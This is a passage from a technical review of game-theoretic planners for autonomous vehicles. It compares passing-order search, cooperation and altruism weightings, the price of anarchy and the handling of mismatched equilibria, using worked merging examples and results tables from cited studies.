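The two planners that moved over furthest also collided most often. The collision rates of the other four are too similar to rank, since a single collision in 100 runs could be due to chance. The evidence for using branches is the safety margin, which was larger than with a single Nash plan in most scenarios. In one scenario that Zhang and colleagues picked out, a car in the target lane slowed down for a second and then accelerated. All three planners they compared began to change lanes and then tried to return. The one that assumed others would yield turned back too late and crashed. The shortest time to collision, assuming that both cars kept their speed and heading, was 4.1 seconds with branches and 2.5 seconds with a single Nash plan.

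Recorded drivers cannot make room for the ego car, so the recorded traffic is difficult for any planner that relies on cooperation. The reacting traffic is probably easier than real traffic, because it follows almost the same model that the planner uses for prediction. The scenarios are also too short to show how many merges each planner would have completed.

### Searching the passing orders

Solvers such as ALGAMES tend to keep the passing order of their starting guess. *Tactical Game-theoretic Decision-making with Homotopy Class Constraints* (Khayyat, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) makes the order an explicit part of the problem. A homotopy class is a family of trajectories that can change smoothly into one another without a collision. In this planner, each car follows a fixed path and controls only its acceleration, so a class corresponds to a passing order.

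Where two paths overlap, a binary variable indicates which car enters the overlap first. For a given order, at least one of three linear conditions must hold at every time step: the second car has not yet reached the overlap, it is far enough behind the first car, or the first car has already left. Each car's cost depends only on its own effort and progress, so this is a potential game, and the joint plan with the lowest total cost is an equilibrium. A mixed-integer solver can find this plan and prove that no other order gives a lower total cost over the 3.5-second planning horizon.

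With $n$ overlaps there are $2^n$ orders. Khayyat and colleagues simulated four cars with four overlaps at a roundabout from a German traffic dataset, which gives 16 orders. Two of them end in deadlock because car 1 waits for car 3, car 3 for car 2 and car 2 for car 1, each at the first overlap on its path. The best order is also circular, but each of the three cars goes first at its first overlap and second at its next, so traffic keeps moving.

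| Search | Total computing time | Time until all cars had left |
|---|---|---|
| Best order, fixed in advance | 3.25 s | 10.4 s |
| Slowest order, fixed in advance | 11.28 s | 31.3 s |
| Solver also chooses the order | 4.62 s | 10.4 s |
| No variables for the order | 15.83 s | 10.4 s |

The order greatly affects how long individual drivers wait. One car waited 0.4 seconds at the entrance in the best order and 21.7 seconds in the slowest. Trying the 14 workable orders one after another took about 102 seconds of computing time, compared with 4.62 seconds when the solver chose the order itself. The order variables help because they link the yes-or-no choices at different time steps, which lets the solver rule out many combinations at once. Khayyat and colleagues report that this makes the search about five times faster, which fits the run in which they fixed the best order in advance. The search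 was 3.4 times faster when the solver also had to find the order.

The number of orders doubles with each added overlap, so ten overlaps give 1,024. Traffic rules could reduce the search by fixing some of the variables, for example by always letting an ambulance go first.

Khayyat and colleagues also argue that cars planning separately are less likely to choose different equilibria if each searches all the orders, except in rare, highly symmetric cases. This requires the cars to know one another's costs and to agree on their positions and speeds. Near-ties may also be more common than Khayyat and colleagues suggest, because cars that reach a merge at about the same time are the most likely to be in conflict. If A and B both had a target of 9 m, each order would have a total cost of 4, and a tiny difference in their measurements could lead each planner to put its own car first.

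### An automated Renault Zoé and a human driver

The results so far come from simulation. In July 2026, *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* presented tests in which an automated Renault Zoé shared an intersection with a human driver. The Zoé's planner treats the encounter as a two-player game in which each player chooses its path and speed. The Zoé minimizes a cost that combines travel time, jerk and a safety term that grows when the zones around the two cars come too close. The planner models the human driver as minimizing a cost of the same form.

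For any pair of strategies, let $\Delta_v$ be the largest amount by which the Zoé could lower its cost by changing only its own strategy, and let $\Delta_o$ be the same quantity for the other car. The solver looks for the pair that minimizes

$$D = \Delta_v + \Delta_o$$

$D$ is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the merging example, $D$ is 0 with A at 11 m and B at 7 m. With A at 4 m and B at 8 m, $D$ is 16 because A would gain 16 by going ahead of B, which shows that this equilibrium is only local.

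Computing $D$ exactly would take too long, so the solver estimates it by comparing each strategy with a random sample of alternatives. The estimate can be too low but never too high. With A at 4 m and B at 8 m, A can gain only by moving to a position between 12 and 16 m. If the sample contains no position in that range, the estimate is zero and the solver wrongly accepts the plan as an equilibrium.

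The sampled version also departs from the definition of a generalized Nash equilibrium, because it draws alternatives from all of a car's strategies, including those that violate the shared constraints. Unless the software filters those out, collision avoidance is only a soft penalty in the safety term.

The solver uses particle swarm optimization, in which each particle is a complete pair of plans. In every iteration, a particle keeps some of its previous motion and moves partly towards the best pair it has found and partly towards the best pair any particle has found. In the convergence example, the best value of $D$ was close to zero after about ten iterations. The table gives the average time over 100 solver runs for each setting, with 95% confidence intervals.

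| Strategies for the two cars | Average time |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 19.5 ± 1.2 ms |
| 100 and 100 | 20.3 ± 2.0 ms |
| 100 and 160 | 31.2 ± 2.4 ms |
| 160 and 160 | 48.5 ± 2.4 ms |

The claim that the solver converges in under 50 ms applies to these averages. In the largest setting, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 12 ms, so many individual runs probably took longer than 50 ms. Those runs would still be fast enough for ten updates a second.

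The road tests took place on a closed track near Versailles that reproduces a four-way intersection without signals. The two cars approached from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one scenario, the human driver went first. About two seconds in, the Zoé's planner predicted that the other car would clear the shared area in time. The Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s but did not stop. The other car left the shared area after 5.9 seconds, and the Zoé crossed at 6.8 seconds. In the other scenario, the Zoé went first. It slowed to 3.5 m/s for the turn and was out of the intersection before the human driver arrived.

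These tests show that the planner can control a real car near a human driver, but they give little evidence of whether it needs the game. When the Zoé went first, the other car was too far away to create an immediate conflict. When the human went first, a planner that simply forecast the other car's motion might have slowed down in the same way. The paper doesn't compare the Zoé's planner with any other on the track. It also doesn't give the number of drives, since the 100 runs are repetitions of the calculation. Its conclusion mentions early merging, but both scenarios are crossings.

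The method currently handles only two players. Each additional car would add its own variables to the search and a distance constraint with every other car. The paper leaves this extension to future work.

### Weighting the ego car against the others

Kessler, Esterle and Knoll (2020), in *Linear Differential Games for Cooperative Behavior Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, also use mixed-integer programming, but they let the engineer set how much the ego car's interests count. For $M$ cars, their planner minimizes

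$$\lambda J^{\text{ego}} + \frac{1-\lambda}{M-1} \sum_{j \ne \text{ego}} J^j$$

plus a penalty for using up an extra safety margin. They call $\lambda$ the cooperation factor, although a higher value makes the ego car more egoistic. At 0, the planner ignores the ego car's own goal, and at 1, it ignores everybody else's. Kessler (2022), in *Cooperative Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, explains that the aim is a car that drives neither too passively nor too aggressively for other road users to accept.

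If A is the ego car in the merging example, the planner puts A at $12 - 2\lambda$ metres and B at $8 - 2\lambda$ metres. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 moves the plan through the whole range of equilibria with A first. The factor $\lambda$ corresponds to the aggressiveness factor of Pustilnik and Borrelli, with $\alpha = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The weighted cost is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ with A first and $18\lambda(1-\lambda)$ with B first, so A goes first for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

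Kessler and colleagues tried different values in a simulation of two cars that approach each other head-on, each with the middle of the road as its preferred line. The table shows each car's deviation from that line, summed over all time steps.

| $\lambda$ | Ego car | Other car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7 m | 19.6 m |
| 0.2 | 30.8 m | 21.4 m |
| 0.4 | 28.4 m | 22.9 m |
| 0.5 | 23.0 m | 28.3 m |
| 0.6 | 22.9 m | 28.4 m |
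| 0.8 | 21.4 m | 30.8 m |
| 1 | 19.6 m | 54.7 m |

Most of the change happens near the two ends, where one car's goal has almost no weight. Even at 0.5, the cars share the detour unequally, although the road and their goals are symmetric. There is probably a mirror-image plan with the same total cost, in which the ego car makes the larger detour, and the solver has to return one of the two.

The 2020 paper doesn't test a merge. Kessler's thesis adds simulations of a motorway, an intersection and a slow urban road with different levels of cooperation. It also reports three drives on public roads, in which the planner ran in real time with several obstacles around the car.

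In the head-on test, both cars followed the joint plan. Kessler and colleagues also simulated a race in which a faster ego car started behind a car that ignored it and kept to its own ideal line. With $\lambda$ below 0.1, the ego car never overtook. At 0.3 it passed after about 40 seconds, and at 0.8 after about 17 seconds. Above 0.85, it caused a crash.

The crash happened because $\lambda$ also changes the planner's prediction of the other car's motion. A joint plan that gives the other car's goal little weight predicts that this car will move aside, which it was not planning to do. In the merging example, if B ignores A and drives to its own target at 8 m, the cars end up $4 - 2\lambda$ metres apart, which is 3.8 m at $\lambda = 0.1$ but only 2.2 m at $\lambda = 0.9$.

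## How do cooperative and competitive objectives change strategies and collisions?

Kim and colleagues tested one planner with both kinds of objective. The competitive objective rewarded each car's lead in a race, and the cooperative objective rewarded the cars' combined progress at a junction.

### One planner for a race and a junction

Kim and colleagues used DG-SQP beforehand to compute equilibria from random starting states, and trained a small neural network to predict how each encounter ends, so the planner doesn't solve a game while the car is driving. They collected about 1,800 samples for the race and about 2,000 for each of eight types of encounter at the junction. From some starts the solver found no collision-free solution. They kept these starts in the data with a low reward so that the network would rate such states as bad.

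On the road, each car plans one second ahead using a forecast of the other car's motion, and the final term of its cost function is the network's prediction. The naive planner used for comparison replaces only that term with the lead or the combined progress at the end of that second.

In the race, the slower car started ahead and followed a speed profile 10% below the faster car's. Each pairing of planners ran from 100 different starts. When both cars used naive planners, the faster car won about half the races. When both used the learned value, the faster car won consistently, by an average of 6.5 car lengths. When only the faster car used the learned value, it won every race, by an average of 8.1 lengths. When only the slower car used it, the faster car lost every race, by an average of 1.4 lengths.

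The naive planner scores a plan only by distance along the track, not by where across the track it ends. The learned value favours positions near the racing line, although the network was given no information about that line. Part of the learned value's advantage may come from its longer horizon, since the network estimates the result 25 steps after the plan ends, while the naive planner scores only the one-second plan itself. A naive planner with a longer horizon would have made the comparison fairer.

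At the junction, both cars started from rest, and each type of encounter again had 100 starts. The table shows how often the planners found a safe plan at every step without using the emergency brake. With the learned value, the cars never ended in gridlock.

| Encounter | Naive, always a safe plan | Naive, gridlock | Learned, always a safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on; left turn into the same exit | 25% | 6% | 99% |
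| Left turns from neighbouring roads | 1% | 80% | 97% |
| Both straight on, crossing | 37% | 22% | 100% |
| Left turn and right turn into the same exit | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Straight on; right turn into the same exit | 93% | 1% | 99% |
| Straight on; left turn across it from a neighbouring road | 0% | 43% | 99% |
| Left turns from opposite roads | 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Straight on; oncoming left turn | 1% | 57% | 98% |

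The naive planner worked well only when one of the cars was turning right. When one car went straight and the other turned left across its path from a neighbouring road, the naive planner always needed the emergency brake, but more than half of the pairs of cars avoided gridlock.

Kim and colleagues show in one encounter how the learned value prevents gridlock. Four seconds in, it leads one car to aim for 2 to 3 m/s and the other for 4 to 5 m/s, so one yields and the other goes first. Both cars use the same network, which learned a passing order from the equilibria in its training data and so works as a convention. The cooperative reward may therefore not explain why the cars avoid gridlock. A network trained to predict only a car's own progress would probably have learned the same order.

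Comparing the race with the junction does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the roads, vehicle models and starting conditions also differ. The simulation also supplied the forecasts, with some noise in the race and none at the junction. In several encounters the average planning time was close to the 100 ms available, so many plans would come too late in a real car.

A cleaner experiment would need only one set of solved games, because competitive, selfish and cooperative cars have the same open-loop equilibria when their objectives are separable. Those games could train three networks, one to predict a car's lead, one its own progress and one the combined progress. Cars using each network could then drive on the same road.

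Recent work on related planners does not directly address how cooperative and competitive objectives compare. *A Game-Theoretic MPC Planner for Cooperative and Adversarial Drone Coordination* (2026) covers both cooperative and adversarial encounters, but its matched comparison keeps the cooperative costs fixed and varies the type of equilibrium. *Learning monotone game-theoretic linear MPC* (2026) solves the game while the system runs and learns the players' cost weights from data.

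### One merge with different degrees of altruism

Psychologists describe how much people care about others' outcomes by their social value orientation, usually written as an angle $\varphi$. A driver whose own reward is $r_i$, and who sees others receive $r_{-i}$, maximizes

$$r_i \cos\varphi + r_{-i} \sin\varphi$$

When the angle $\varphi$ is 0 degrees, the driver is selfish. At 45 degrees both rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the others' reward counts. Negative angles describe competitive drivers. For two cars, the angle has the same effect as giving the other car's cost a weight of $\theta = \tan\varphi$. Kessler and colleagues' cooperation factor is similar, but it weights the costs in a single joint plan.

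In *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria*, Calderone and Oishi (2024) credit Schwarting and colleagues with bringing social value orientation to driving in 2019, in a study that inferred the orientation angle from how people merged and turned left. Lin and Tian consider games with such angles a significant improvement on purely selfish or competitive models, because drivers differ in their preferences.

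*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to varying only the objective. The team trained automated cars with angles from 0 to 90 degrees and tested them all in the same simulated merge. Four automated cars share a motorway with simulated human drivers while another car approaches on the ramp. The merging car cannot stop, so it crashes into the barrier if the merge fails.

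Crashes and failed merges were both less frequent at an intermediate angle than at either extreme. At 90 degrees, a car's reward excludes its own speed and comfort, which may explain why complete altruism did worse.

The outcome also depended on whose rewards the automated cars counted. Toghi and colleagues found that when a human was driving the merging car, most merges failed if the automated cars were selfish, and most still failed if they were altruistic only towards one another. When the automated cars also counted the human drivers' rewards, 12.2% of merges failed and 12.8% of runs contained a crash. When only one car was altruistic, 74.4% of merges failed and 74.5% of runs contained a crash. They had designed the merge so that no single car could make it possible, so this result doesn't show that one altruistic car would be useless elsewhere.

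The altruistic cars slowed down to open a gap, but on average both the automated and the human-driven cars travelled further than when the automated cars were selfish. The altruistic part of the reward included a large bonus for a successful merge, so a selfish car got nothing for letting the other car in. The experiment therefore tests the effect of that bonus as much as the effect of concern for others in general. Toghi and colleagues trained the cars with reinforcement learning and did not check whether the resulting behaviour was an equilibrium.

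Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, compare selfish and altruistic cars among aggressive, moderate and cautious human drivers. They also write that neither pure selfishness nor pure altruism is best, but they refer to the earlier study for the choice of angle, so they do not independently confirm its result.

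### The cost that a selfish car leaves out

The merging example shows why concern for others can affect safety. Replace the hard 4 m gap with a soft penalty that each car pays when the cars are too close. If $c$ is the shortfall, meaning the number of metres missing from the 4 m, the costs are

$$J_A = \tfrac12 (x_A - 10)^2 + \tfrac12 k c^2, \qquad J_B = \tfrac12 (x_B - 8)^2 + \tfrac12 k c^2$$

Each car adds $\theta$ times the other's cost to its own. The other car's distance from its target is separable, so it has no influence on the choice, but the other car's penalty does. With $K = k(1 + \theta)$ and A ahead, the gradient conditions are

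$$x_A = 10 + Kc, \qquad x_B = 8 - Kc$$

Since $c = 4 - (x_A - x_B)$, the gap is

$$x_A - x_B = \frac{2 + 8K}{1 + 2K}$$

The table shows the results for $k = 1$. The last three columns add up both cars' original costs, without the weight $\theta$.

| $\theta$ | Gap | Cost of missing the targets | Penalty for closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (competitive) | 3.00 m | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
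| 0 (selfish) | 3.33 m | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 1 (equal weight) | 3.60 m | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 (mostly altruistic) | 3.78 m | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

If a selfish A moves forward by a centimetre, both cars' penalties fall by the same amount, but A counts only the reduction in its own. Economists call the uncounted effect on the other car an externality. If each car gives the other's objective the same weight as its own, it counts both reductions, and the result is the social optimum. With even more altruism, the cars give up more progress than the extra distance is worth to them.

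This externality disappears under a hard constraint that forbids gaps below 4 m, since the cars then keep 4 m however they weigh each other's costs. Without a hard constraint, the gap approaches 4 m as $k$ grows, for every $\theta$ above −1. With $k = 100$, the shortfall is 2 cm for competitive cars, 1 cm for selfish ones and 0.5 cm for those that weigh both costs equally. Even under the hard constraint, each car can still force the other to make room, though racing rules that require one car to leave space partly determine which car must do so.

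The gap depends on $k$ and $\theta$ only through $K$. Two selfish cars that weight their own safety half as much ($k = 0.5$) therefore end up 3 m apart, just like two competitive cars with $k = 1$, and an observer could not tell reckless drivers from competitive ones by the gap alone. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) criticizes the use of a single number for social value orientation on similar grounds, because it confuses a reckless driver, who has little concern for anybody, with a selfish one. The paper adds that drivers usually can't tell where another car is going, so they can realistically be considerate only about its safety and comfort. This limit doesn't affect the merging example, because the other car's target drops out.

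### Faster and less safe

Li and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Path Planning Games*, studied the same externality with whole paths. Their agents are squares that move on a plane under random disturbances. Each minimizes a weighted sum of its travel time and a measure of its collision risk. Li and Vorobeychik computed equilibria by iterated best response, which converged in all their experiments, and compared these equilibria with the joint plan with the lowest total cost. They tested two agents meeting head-on, two moving side by side, and crossings with two and three agents.

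Total costs at equilibrium were close to the optimum, but agents reached their goals sooner and were often much less safe than at the optimum. The difference was largest when agents met head-on or moved side by side. Li and Vorobeychik attribute it to each agent's objective leaving out damage to the other agent. When agents could correct their paths after observing a disturbance, the equilibria were usually closer to the optimum.

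The selfish cars in the merging example follow the same pattern. Their total cost is only 11% above the optimum, but their penalty for closeness is almost three times the optimal one, and they miss their targets by less. Near an optimum, a small change can alter both parts of the cost a lot but barely affect their sum, because the cars gain back in progress almost all that they lose in safety.

Li and Vorobeychik measure safety by adding up a transformed collision risk over all time steps, not by counting crashes. Cutting a risk from 1% to 0.1% improves the score by 0.54, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% improves it by 0.44, even though the first cut prevents ten times as many collisions. Some of the difference they found may therefore come from changes in risks that were already tiny.

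*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (October 2026) simulates drivers as players in a Nash game who plan 5 seconds ahead and replan every half second. Raising the weight that every driver gives to conflicts from 100 to 1,000, with all other parameters fixed, reduced the share of scenarios with a collision from 43% to 12%. The vehicles also braked more gently because they adjusted to each other earlier. With a stronger barrier that acts only when vehicles nearly touch, there were no collisions or deadlocks in 93 scenarios.

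In the merging example, this tenfold increase corresponds to multiplying $k$, and therefore $K$, by ten. Making selfish cars weigh both costs equally only doubles $K$. A designer who mainly wants fewer collisions can therefore reduce them more by raising the penalty or adding a hard constraint than by making the cars altruistic.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the measure in 1999, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), although economists had known since at least 1920 that selfish behaviour can be inefficient. The best-known result concerns drivers choosing routes. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and the travel time on another, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road and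 need an hour each, while an even split would average 45 minutes. The ratio is 4/3, and it can't be higher in any network where travel times grow linearly with traffic.

Inefficiency can be much higher for cars that share a lane. With a hard gap in the merging example, the worst true equilibria put B first, with A at 6 m and B at 10 m, or A at 8 m and B at 12 m. Both give a total of 10, compared with 1 at the optimum. In equilibria with A first, the total is at most 2, so most of the inefficiency comes from the wrong passing order.

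*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) derives upper limits for driving games with soft proximity costs. Its model divides the road and the planning time into a grid of cells, and each car occupies the cells it covers. Copies of this grid represent different degrees of proximity. A car occupies a wider area on each further copy, so two cars can share cells before they touch. Each car incurs a cost for every cell it occupies, given by a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in the number of cars using that cell. With $d = 1$, each additional car nearby adds the same amount to the cost, as in most driving games.

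The limit also depends on personal costs, such as time and comfort. Let $\rho$ be a ratio such that every car's personal cost is at least $\rho$ times its proximity cost, at every equilibrium and at the optimum. For $d = 1$, their theorem simplifies to

$$\text{price of anarchy} \le \frac{5 + 3\rho}{2 + 3\rho}$$

The table shows the limits for several values.

| Degree $d$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 1$ | $\rho = 2$ | $\rho = 5$ |
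|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

If personal costs dominate, the cars hardly affect one another and the price of anarchy approaches 1.

Zanardi and colleagues also estimated the price of anarchy in simulation. They trained the cars separately to represent equilibria and trained one policy for all the cars to represent the social optimum. Between 5 and 10 training runs converged in each setting.

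| Scenario | 2 cars | 3 cars | 4 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Merging | 1.41 | 1.16 | 1.27 |

Different runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars crossed in different orders. Zanardi and colleagues acknowledge that these values underestimate the true values, since a few runs are unlikely to find the worst equilibrium. The joint policy may also have missed the true optimum, which would lower the estimates further. The limits apply to open-loop plans, while the trained cars react to what they see.

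### Why the ratios look so different

The price of anarchy depends on which fixed costs the total includes, which is why a price of 10 in the merging example seems to contradict a limit of 2.5. With the soft penalty and $k = 1$, selfish cars also have an equilibrium with B first, where A ends at 8 m and B at 10 m. The total is 8, again ten times the optimum of 0.8.

The penalty $\tfrac12 c^2$ fits the model of Zanardi and colleagues with $d = 1$, if each car occupies stretches of lane of every length up to 4 m. But that model penalizes each car for the cells it occupies even when it is alone on the road, which here adds 8 units per car. Adding 16 to both totals doesn't change how the cars drive, but it lowers the ratio from $8/0.8 = 10$ to $24/16.8$, or about 1.4.

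Both total costs in the simulations include fixed parts, such as a constant cost for every time step, so a price of anarchy of 1.4 doesn't mean that the cars waste little of the cost they could influence. The difference between the two totals would be more informative, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

Zanardi and colleagues conclude that self-interested cars can do almost as well as coordinated ones, while Li and Vorobeychik warn that self-interest makes driving more dangerous. These results are compatible, because Li and Vorobeychik also found total costs close to the optimum and saw the danger only when they looked at safety separately. Zanardi and colleagues report totals that combine proximity, time, comfort and crashes, so their ratios are a poor measure of collisions.

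### When more altruism hurts

Calderone and Oishi analysed two-player games with quadratic costs and no constraints, and found that altruism can make an equilibrium diverge to infinity. In one of their examples, two agents have crossing paths, and each agent's cost rises with its effort and its deviation from its path. To keep the agents apart, the cost also falls with the square of the distance between them, however far apart they already are.

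When both agents had an angle of 22.5 degrees, their paths stayed close to those of selfish agents. As the angle approached certain values, the paths became erratic and grew without limit. For equally altruistic agents, Calderone and Oishi found two such values, about 38 and 57 degrees. Above 67.5 degrees, an agent's own problem no longer has a best solution.

The merging example behaves in the same way if the cars receive a reward for distance instead of a penalty for closeness. Let each car's cost include $-0.15\,(x_A - x_B)^2$. The gap at equilibrium is then

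$$x_A - x_B = \frac{2}{1 - 0.6\,(1 + \theta)}$$

Selfish cars end 5 m apart. With $\theta = 0.5$ the gap is 20 m, with $\theta = 0.6$ it is 50 m, and at $\theta = 2/3$ there is no equilibrium. Each car moves away partly for the other's benefit, which gives the other a reason to move further too. With $\theta = 1$ an equilibrium exists again, but B is now 10 m ahead of A.

A planner can avoid this failure by using a penalty that stops once the cars are far enough apart. However, Calderone and Oishi show that equilibria can also become unbounded when both players' costs are strictly convex. In that setting, if both players weight the two costs equally, the equilibrium is the social optimum and stays bounded. Other combinations of angles can produce unbounded equilibria, and a designer who adjusts the level of cooperation by trial and error could reach one of these combinations by accident.

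Altruism can also make a bad passing order more stable. The table shows the total of both cars' original costs at each equilibrium, again using the soft penalty for closeness with $k = 1$.

| $\theta$ | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (competitive) | 1.25 | no equilibrium |
| 0 (selfish) | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| 1 (equal weight) | 0.80 | 7.2 |

When B goes first, a competitive A would push ahead because it gives little weight to being too close to B, and this would end the inefficient order. A selfish A would gain nothing by switching, and a fully cooperative A would increase the total cost by switching alone. The cooperative cars therefore stay at nine times the lowest possible cost, even though both aim to minimize the total. The same problem occurred with the lorry and the car at the narrow junction when both tried to minimize their combined delay.

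Changing which car goes first requires both cars to change their plans together. A planner can arrange this by comparing equilibria before it chooses one. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) presents a planner that looks for the Nash equilibrium that minimizes a given global cost, such as the sum of all the robots' costs or a measure of fairness. An outside authority could set this criterion, for example to decide who has the right of way.

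## What happens when the other driver does not play the same equilibrium?

A planner that compares equilibria can find a good passing order, but its plan works only if the other car follows the same equilibrium. The table shows where A and B end up in the merging example when they follow different equilibria.

| A plans for | B plans for | A ends at | B ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, equal split | B first, equal split | 11 m | 11 m | 0 m |
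| B first, equal split | A first, equal split | 7 m | 7 m | 0 m |
| A first, B makes all the room | A first, A makes all the room | 10 m | 8 m | 2 m |
| A first, B makes all the room | A first, equal split | 10 m | 7 m | 3 m |
| A first, A makes all the room | A first, B makes all the room | 12 m | 6 m | 6 m |

In the first two rows, the cars plan for different orders and head for the same spot. In real traffic, two drivers who both yield would more often stop in their own lanes and lose time, because each would see the other braking before the lanes join.

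In the other rows, both cars expect A to go first but disagree about who makes room. If A expects B to end at $t_A$ and B plans to end at $t_B$, the gap is $4 + t_A - t_B$. The gap is too small if B goes further than A expects, and larger than necessary if B stops shorter.

The fourth row can arise when A plans as a leader and B plans for a normalized equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a review, notes that the right equilibrium model depends on whether the drivers negotiate simultaneously or one commits first. Two planners may classify the same interaction differently.

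### Does replanning repair the mismatch?

*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* describes simulations of such mismatches but gives no counts. When the robots carried out fixed plans from different equilibria, they collided in most cases. In a second version, each robot replanned at every step using the others' latest positions, but always chose the equilibrium best for itself. Almost all scenarios still ended in a collision. The exceptions had simple geometry, such as a racetrack where the cars started far apart.

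The merging example shows why replanning didn't help. A's preferred equilibrium puts A at 10 m and B at 6 m, while B's puts A at 12 m and B at 8 m. Each car therefore drives to its own target as if the other weren't there, and solving the game again gives the same targets. Replanning failed in simulations where every car selected equilibria selfishly, which is a harsh test.

A shared selection rule works better. If both planners choose the order with the lower total cost, they can choose different orders only when the two totals are nearly equal, which happens when the cars' targets almost coincide.

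Replanning resolves a disagreement about who goes first if the cars' targets move apart. But if both cars expect to go first, both speed up, and if both expect to go second, both brake. In either case, their targets shift by similar amounts and stay close together, so the tie that caused the disagreement remains.

Adapting to the other car can also prolong the disagreement if both cars do it. When each detects that the other plans to go first, both switch to yielding. Each then detects that the other is yielding, and both switch back. If each car instead switched independently with probability one half, there would be a one-half chance in each round that exactly one switched, so the disagreement would last two rounds on average.

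### Inferring what the other driver wants

The planners considered so far mostly assume that the cars' objectives are known to one another. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) drops this assumption. Its planner estimates each driver's preferred lane and speed from the last second of observed positions and headings. It solves the game with its current estimate, compares the resulting trajectories with the observations, and differentiates the KKT conditions to calculate how the equilibrium would change with the estimate. It uses this derivative to improve the estimate in up to 30 small steps, then solves the game once more and carries out the first step of its own plan.

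Suppose A doesn't know B's target $\theta$ and assumes that A goes first with equal multipliers. For targets of 6 m or more, B would end at

$$x_B = \frac{\theta + 6}{2}$$

If B is heading for 7 m, A correctly infers that B's target is 8 m. If B expects A to make all the room and heads for 8 m, A wrongly infers a target of 10 m. A's plan is still safe because it ends at 12 m, which leaves the full 4 m gap. An error about B's objective can therefore make up for an error about how the cars share the work of making room.

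Inferring B's target cannot correct an error about the order. If B intends to go first and heads for 11 m, A infers a target of 16 m and plans to go to 15 m to stay ahead. With B first, the correct formula is $x_B = (\theta + 14)/2$, which gives the true target of 8 m. Both explanations fit B's movement perfectly, so A can decide between them only if it has prior information about B's likely target.

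Liu and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated merge with up to seven cars. The table shows the number of collisions in 100 trials.

| Planner | 3 cars | 5 cars | 7 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers objectives, with distance constraints | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Infers objectives, with only a soft penalty | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Guesses objectives from the starting lane and speed | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Forecasts constant speed, without a game | 28 | 44 | 43 |

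The distance constraints matter during inference because a driver keeping clear of another car moves differently from one free to follow their own preference. Liu (2023), in *On Game-Theoretic Planning with Unknown Opponents' Objectives*, isolated this effect by removing only the constraints from the inference. With seven cars, collisions rose from 1 to 5, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

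The planner's time step was 100 ms. An update took 81 ms on average with three cars but 680 ms with seven. When a neural network supplied the first guess, the time with seven cars fell to 274 ms, and there were 3 collisions.

These trials test how the ego car copes when it doesn't know the other drivers' objectives, but not when it doesn't know which equilibrium they are playing. The simulated drivers solved a single game together and followed its solution, and the ego car assumed equal multipliers. The constant-speed planner was at a particular disadvantage because the other cars planned as if it were a player in their game. Liu acknowledges that this model of the other drivers is rather idealized and that real drivers' objectives may change during an encounter.

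In the thesis, Liu also tried replacing the single best guess with a probability distribution. He trained a neural network on the speeds of simulated drivers, most of whom wanted to travel at about 4 or 14 m/s. The network correctly assigned probability to both speeds for a driver in between, but its estimates tended to be confident and wrong for drivers faster than any in the training data.

### Inferring which equilibrium the other driver follows

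Even if A knows B's target, it may not know which order B has in mind. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, treat the equilibrium as the unknown. Their robot solves the game from 50 random starting guesses and keeps the solutions as hypotheses. Every tenth of a second, it predicts the next positions, headings and speeds under each hypothesis and gives more weight to the hypotheses whose predictions match what happens. It merges duplicates and follows its own part of the most likely equilibrium.

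The time this takes depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Suppose B brakes under one hypothesis and accelerates under the other, and the predicted speeds differ by 0.2 m/s at each step. With the error variance of 0.1 that Peters and colleagues used, an observation that exactly matches one hypothesis multiplies the odds in its favour by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Starting from even odds, A needs 15 such observations, or 1.5 seconds, to be 95% sure.

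In Peters and colleagues' simulations of three players crossing the same area, the method found eight kinds of equilibrium. In two, the players circled one another, and the other six were the possible orders of passing. Over 100 runs, the robot and the simulated people all had lower costs than when the robot picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. With five players, the robot's own improvement was even larger, but a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average. The study used soft penalties for closeness and did not report whether any collisions occurred.

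Their robot adapts to people who have already agreed among themselves and do not adapt in turn. This avoids the endless switching that occurs when two cars both adapt, but the switching could return if a second robot ran the same software. Bhatt and colleagues' robot, which waited for a person to choose a side, also relies on the person not adapting to it.

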